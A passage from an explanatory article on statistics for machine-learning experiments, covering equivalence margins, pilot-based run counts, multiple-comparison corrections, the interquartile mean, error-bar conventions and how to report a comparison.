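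Knopov and Shvai then tested the formula on their 1,000 image classifiers by drawing pairs of groups with a true difference of zero and counting how often the test declared equivalence. For a margin of 1.73 accuracy points, the formula gives 12 runs per arm and a predicted power of 83%, and the measured power was 79%. With at least five runs per arm and a predicted power of at least 20%, the prediction was never off by more than 5 percentage points. With five runs per arm, the formula predicted 12% power, but the measured power was 38%. Small groups rarely include one of the very bad runs, so their intervals are narrower than the formula assumes.

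In practice σ is unknown, so the next experiment estimated it from a pilot of five runs per method. Putting the pilot's standard deviation into the formula gave the number of fresh runs to use in the equivalence test. This table shows how often the procedure succeeded over 5,000 repetitions, with a target of 80%. The run totals cover both methods and include the pilot.

| How the run count was set | Margin 1.73 points | Average total runs | Margin 1 point | Average total runs |
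|---|---|---|---|---|
| True spread known, no pilot | 79% | 24 | 80% | 66 |
| Pilot's own estimate | 66% | 34 | 60% | 77 |
| Upper 80% bound on the pilot's variance | 80% | 50 | 78% | 121 |

Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, partly because small samples tend to underestimate the variance, as in pilots for detecting a difference. Even with normally distributed scores of the same spread, the success rates were only 72% and 69%. The rest of the shortfall comes from the long tail, which most pilots missed.

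The upper bound largely fixed the problem but took about one and a half times the resources. This was partly luck, because on these skewed scores the bound exceeded the true variance in only 61% of pilots, not the intended 80%. Knopov and Shvai tested one collection and two margins, with identical methods each time, so the bound may do worse on other benchmarks.

### Three seeds that were enough

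*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* establishes equivalence between two language-model variants, Delayed State and 2x Memory, with only three seeds per variant. Both process an extra token after every input token, but 2x Memory stores about twice as much information while generating text. Their average validation losses differed by about 0.0008, and an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.0034.

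This worked because the runs hardly varied. The published p-value implies a standard error of at most about 0.0018, so the margin was more than five standard errors wide. In the energy-based comparison, the margin was also 0.01 but only 1.25 standard errors wide. Pretraining runs don't always vary this little, however. With the spread reported in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the formula again gives 12 runs per method.

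The choice of margin is less convincing. The two variants were tested because an earlier table suggested that they were close, and nothing indicates that the margin was chosen before the results were known. The only justification is that 0.01 is well below the gaps to the other two models, 0.0153 and 0.034. But the smaller gap is evidence for the paper's main claim, so a difference two thirds as large is hard to call negligible. The conclusion of equivalence would still hold, though, with a margin of 0.005.

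### Where a margin can come from

The best equivalence margins are based on the practical consequences of a difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example for back pain, which patients rate by marking a 100 mm line. The margin is 9 mm, the change at which patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same. For the energy-based models, the margin was 0.01 because the modified sampler was harder to implement and tune, and a smaller gain did not seem worth the extra work. That reason is sensible, but the margin was adopted only at the analysis stage.

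Some papers base the margin on seed noise instead. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), which studies how to make image classifiers forget a class, fixed a margin of 5 points in advance because runs varied by 3 to 4 points and a smaller difference could not be told from noise. That holds for single runs, but averages over many runs can reveal much smaller gaps. Basing the margin on noise also makes it easier to claim equivalence for methods whose results vary more across seeds. A better reason, which the paper also gives, is that an attacker would not benefit from a difference that small.

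When no practical threshold exists, Lakens suggests setting the equivalence margin at the smallest difference that the feasible sample size could reliably rule out. With three runs per method, that is nearly three per-run standard deviations, or about 14 points in Verma's reinforcement learning experiments. This margin accurately reflects what the experiment can rule out, but calling the methods equivalent would mislead most readers.

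An equivalence result can depend heavily on the chosen margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared five ways of routing words through a language model made of many small subnetworks, with three seeds each, and declared all ten pairs equivalent within 0.03 in loss. They justified 0.03 partly by seed noise and partly by the 0.033 advantage of a standard router, which they treat as a clear difference. So a gap nearly as large as one they count as real can still fall within the margin.

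The test also resampled batches of validation text while keeping the trained models fixed, so it ignored seed variation. Applying Welch's method to the published scores of two variants, Wide and Deep, gives a 90% interval of about 0.0005 to 0.025 for the gap in loss. That pair still passes with an equivalence margin of 0.03 but would fail with a margin of 0.02.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, handled the timing of the margin better. Yuan fine-tuned a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and measured the damage to three other skills. Yuan set a 5-point margin after two pilot seeds, before training six new ones, and called it a matter of judgement. Over all eight seeds, extracting data from documents lost 0.6 points and passed, while sorting queries into categories lost 30 points.

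Accuracy on the third skill, writing structured commands, fell 3.5 points. The interval over seeds fit inside the five-point margin, but the interval from resampling the questions did not. Yuan had required both to fit, so equivalence was not shown. Requiring both helped here, because five points is a generous margin for a model that starts near 100%, and the model's error rate had risen from 1.25% to nearly 5%.

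### Choosing the margin afterwards

Anyone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always claim equivalence. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) gives the example of a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and a margin of 0.51. The energy-based models would likewise count as equivalent with a margin of 0.044. In simulations, the more the margin depended on the data, the more often the test led to a false claim of equivalence.

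The margin should not depend on the data, and setting it in advance is the simplest way to ensure this. Campbell and Gustafson describe an inhaled insulin trial that had no margin. US regulators still accepted the claim that the drug was not meaningfully worse, by applying the standard margin for insulins. A margin set in advance can also be too wide. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met theirs, but the regulators judged it too generous and refused approval. Since researchers benefit from wide margins, Campbell and Gustafson recommend asking an independent party to set them.

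*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) proposes replacing the fixed margin, which researchers can rarely justify, with the smallest margin that the data support. This is the end of the 90% interval further from zero. It is a valid bound because the true difference is smaller in at least 95% of valid experiments. The margin is 0.043 for the energy-based models and under 0.005 for the two pretraining variants. Critics object that a test at that margin succeeds by construction, so it can't confirm anything.

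The objection is valid for the word "equivalent" but doesn't affect the bound. If a paper reports the 90% interval beside the margin, as Knopov and Shvai recommend, readers who find the margin too generous can apply a stricter one.

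## Several benchmarks, several models, and how to report the result

Papers usually compare a new method with several older ones on several benchmarks, and each test at the 0.05 level carries a risk of a false positive. For m independent tests of methods that are truly equal, Williams gives the chance of at least one false positive as 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m, which is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

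Comparisons between training methods are rarely independent. If the same three runs supply the scores on ten benchmarks, one lucky run may raise many of the ten scores. If four new methods are compared with the same baseline, three unlucky baseline runs make all four look better. Correlation like this usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but false positives then tend to occur together.

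### Corrections and their price

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value must be below 0.005. It also works for correlated tests, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

Sture Holm published a less conservative version of the Bonferroni correction in 1979. The researcher sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Suppose four methods have p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20 against a baseline. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all of them, so only the first is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two are significant.

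Holm's method still keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose k of the m methods truly equal the baseline. When the procedure reaches the first of those k, it has tested at most m − k others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls below 0.05/k is at most 5%.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for papers that run many tests and report which ones are significant. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with thresholds that rise in equal steps, here 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as significant, which gives three of the four here. The procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false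 positive.

With few runs, correcting for multiple comparisons requires a large gap between means. The table shows the gap needed for significance after a Bonferroni correction when both arms have the same sample standard deviation s.

| Runs per arm | Critical value, one comparison | Critical value, ten comparisons | Gap needed, one comparison | Gap needed, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
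| 3 | 2.78 | 5.60 | 2.27 s | 4.57 s |
| 5 | 2.31 | 3.83 | 1.46 s | 2.42 s |
| 10 | 2.10 | 3.20 | 0.94 s | 1.43 s |

With three runs per arm and the 5-point standard deviation that Verma measured in reinforcement learning for language models, the Bonferroni correction would raise the gap needed for significance from 11 points to 23. Holm's method helps little here, because the smallest p-value must still pass the full Bonferroni threshold.

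*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests applying the Bonferroni correction to bootstrap intervals. With three runs per arm, the correction can't bring the false positive rate of each comparison below 10%, however strict it is. If two methods are equally good, there is a 10% chance that every run of one beats every run of the other. When that happens, every resampled difference has the same sign, so the interval excludes zero at any confidence level.

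### One primary comparison, or one average per run

Researchers can avoid a multiple-testing correction by planning fewer tests. The same guide advises choosing one primary metric tied to the main claim before the experiment, and reporting a few secondary metrics whether or not they favor the new method. Only the primary comparison then needs a test at 0.05. This works only if researchers choose the metric before seeing the results, because picking the best of ten benchmarks afterwards amounts to running ten tests.

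Another option is to average each run's scores over the whole suite and run one Welch test on the averages. If the seed noise were equally large and independent on ten benchmarks, the average would have a standard deviation about a third as large as a single benchmark's, and three runs per arm would need a gap of 0.72 s instead of 2.27 s. If a bad seed lowers every score at once, averaging doesn't reduce the noise, but it still replaces ten tests with one. The benchmarks need comparable scales, or the one with the widest range will dominate the average. An average can also hide a loss on one benchmark, so the individual scores should appear beside it.

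In reinforcement learning, each task usually needs its own training runs, so no single run has a score on the whole suite, but the variances can still be combined. For M tasks with n runs per method on each, the squared standard error of the average difference is the sum of the s²/n terms for both methods on every task, divided by M². Satterthwaite's formula extends to this sum. With ten equally noisy tasks and three runs per method on each, the degrees of freedom can reach 40, so the critical value falls to about 2.02 and an average gap of 0.52 standard deviations is enough for significance. If one task is far noisier than the rest, the degrees of freedom can fall to about 2.

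### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed a different summary for suites with few runs. Reinforcement learning papers usually reported the mean or median score over a set of games, without an interval. A few games with huge scores can dominate the mean, while the median leaves out most of the data.

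The interquartile mean pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarter, and averages the rest. A stratified bootstrap gives its confidence interval. It resamples the runs within each task, so every task keeps its number of runs, and recomputes the interquartile mean thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

They found these intervals too narrow with three runs per task and good with about ten or more. The intervals are too narrow mostly because the bootstrap underestimates variance when there are few runs, as described earlier. For a plain average over a large suite, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 89% of the time with three runs per task and 94% with ten.

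Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, are much more pessimistic. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic environments, about 334,000 times per algorithm-environment pair. Treating those scores as the truth, they drew small samples from them and checked how often bootstrap intervals for average performance failed. With equal weight on every environment, the intervals became reliable only at 50 runs per pair according to a figure caption, or above 100 according to the text. Their standard was stricter because the intervals for all eight algorithms had to be right at once. Ten runs per task may therefore be enough to estimate one robust average but far too few to rank eight algorithms.

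They also prefer the ordinary mean, because it keeps the worst runs. Patterson and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same concern about the interquartile mean. They saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In one, some agents learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, and trimming those agents would hide a defect of the algorithm. They think the interquartile mean makes most sense across a collection of environments, where it removes games that are trivial or nearly impossible for every method.

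Some papers still use the interquartile mean within a single environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran nine seeds per method, dropped the two best and two worst, and averaged the middle five. With three seeds, the paper's formula would drop none, so the interquartile mean would equal the ordinary mean.

Pooling over environments doesn't remove the problem either. On one measure, *SUN* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning agents explore, ranks one variant of its method second by the interquartile mean and fifth by the median. That variant collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean excludes those seeds. A trimmed average should be reported with the failure rate, although the paper counts the trimming as a strength because the interquartile mean shows typical performance.

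The stratified bootstrap also holds the set of tasks fixed, so its interval reflects variation between seeds but not uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn to act from recorded behaviour. One algorithm came first overall on 57 data sets for continuous control, such as moving simulated robots. But a different algorithm won on both of their summary measures in 25% of random subsets of ten data sets, and in 15% of random subsets of twenty.

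They also found that scores varied more between training settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and data set, although the two kinds of variation were similar among the best quarter of settings. A team that has barely tuned its methods will usually learn more from trying more settings than from adding seeds.

### What an error bar shows

Papers often print a score as "82.0 ± 1.7" without explaining the second number. It might be the standard deviation s, the standard error s/√n, or the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The table shows what each reading implies for three runs per arm, with the same ± value on both arms.

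| What ±1.7 means | Per-run standard deviation | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 3.9 points |
| Standard error | 2.9 | 6.7 points |
| Margin of a 95% interval | 0.7 | 1.6 points |

A 3-point lead would be significant under one of these readings but not the other two. The standard deviation describes single runs and doesn't shrink as n grows, so it's a poor guide to how precisely the experiment has estimated the mean. The standard error gives the shortest error bars here, but with three normally distributed runs, an interval of one standard error on either side of the sample mean contains the true mean only 58% of the time. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors because they amount to confidence intervals with a low, unstated confidence level. The 95% interval is the best of the three for a single mean, but it doesn't describe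 the difference between two means.

Readers often judge a difference by whether the bars overlap. With equal sample standard deviations, the bars stop overlapping at these gaps:

| Runs per arm | Standard deviation bars | Standard error bars | 95% interval bars | Gap needed by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 s | 1.15 s | 4.97 s | 2.27 s |
| 5 | 2.00 s | 0.89 s | 2.48 s | 1.46 s |
| 10 | 2.00 s | 0.63 s | 1.43 s | 0.94 s |

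No column matches Welch's test exactly. Requiring that the 95% bars not overlap is too strict because it adds the two margins together, as if both means were off by their full margins in opposite directions. The standard error of a difference is instead the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The overlap rule differs even more from the test when each model has few runs, because the spread for each interval is estimated from that model's runs alone.

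Confidence intervals for two models can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. Colas and colleagues compared two DDPG variants with ten runs each. The interval was about 2,910 to 4,470 points of reward for action noise and about 4,280 to 6,360 for weight noise, but the interval for the difference was 420 to 2,850. The reward-repair paper, which used nine seeds, treats overlapping intervals as non-significant, so it may have understated the evidence for its method. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests, but they also recommend computing the interval for the difference when two intervals overlap.

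### The rule of twice the standard deviation

Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, use a simpler rule. They trained models of inkjet droplet shapes with three seeds per configuration and call a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation.

With n runs per arm, a gap of exactly 2 pooled standard deviations gives t = 2/√(2/n) = √(2n). For three runs that is 2.45 with 4 degrees of freedom, so p = 0.07. A rule that requires at least this gap is therefore slightly more lenient than a 5% test when the spreads are equal, and its false positive rate can reach about 13% if one arm is far noisier than the other. With equal spreads, the rate is 18% for two runs per arm, 1.3% for five and 0.03% for ten. Because the required gap stays at 2 pooled standard deviations, extra runs hardly help to detect small improvements.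 With ten runs per arm, the rule would detect a true difference of one standard deviation about 4% of the time, compared with 55% for Welch's test.

Whether a gap passes the rule also depends on how "pooled" is defined. In one comparison, the errors were 0.120 ± 0.001 and 0.136 ± 0.010. Under the usual definition, which takes the square root of the average variance, the gap is 2.25 pooled standard deviations and passes. The paper instead divides by the square root of the summed variances, gets 1.6, and calls the gap not significant, although other ratios in the same table use the usual definition. Elsewhere, the paper reports that no gap between its best interpolation scheme and three rivals passes the rule, but its table includes a pair, 0.114 ± 0.003 and 0.136 ± 0.007, that passes under either definition.

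Welch's test gives p = 0.11 for the first comparison, which supports the paper's caution but not its arithmetic. Readers can check this because Hashemi and colleagues state the number of seeds and label their ± values as sample standard deviations.

### What to put in the paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked authors about clearly defined error bars in its 2019 submission checklist. The 2025 version asked them to state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it covers. The 2026 submission instructions still provide for a checklist. Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason, and the checklist's example is that error bars would require too much computation. Reporting is still uneven. *World Models* (2026), a survey of models that learn to predict their environment, finds that many papers in its area give only means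 or medians with no interval.

Missing run scores also limit what later researchers can report. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning methods, had only average scores per task for some older methods, so it plotted those averages without intervals.

A good report of one comparison starts with the size of the difference and its interval, and puts the p-value last. For the ten invented scores, it could read:

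> Method B scored 2.0 points higher than method A on average (74.0 against 72.0 out of 100, five runs each, 95% confidence interval for the difference −0.7 to 4.7). A two-sided Welch test gave p = 0.12, so these runs do not show which method is better. We chose this comparison before training.

The table beside it holds everything a reader needs to repeat the calculation:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
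| Scores, method A | 70, 72, 71, 74, 73 |
| Scores, method B | 73, 75, 71, 76, 75 |
| Runs started and finished | 5 of 5 for A, 5 of 5 for B |
| Per-run standard deviation (n − 1) | 1.6 for A, 2.0 for B |
| Difference, B minus A | 2.0 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.7 to 4.7 points |
| Test | Welch, two-sided, t = 1.75, 7.6 degrees of freedom, p = 0.12 |
| What the seeds varied | Initial weights and data order; same test questions for every run |
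| Failed runs | None; a run counts as failed if its loss diverges |
| Other comparisons in the paper | None |

If any runs had failed, the table would show how many and why, and the text would report the result with and without them if that changed the conclusion. If the paper had tested B against four other methods, the last row would list those methods and the correction used for multiple comparisons.
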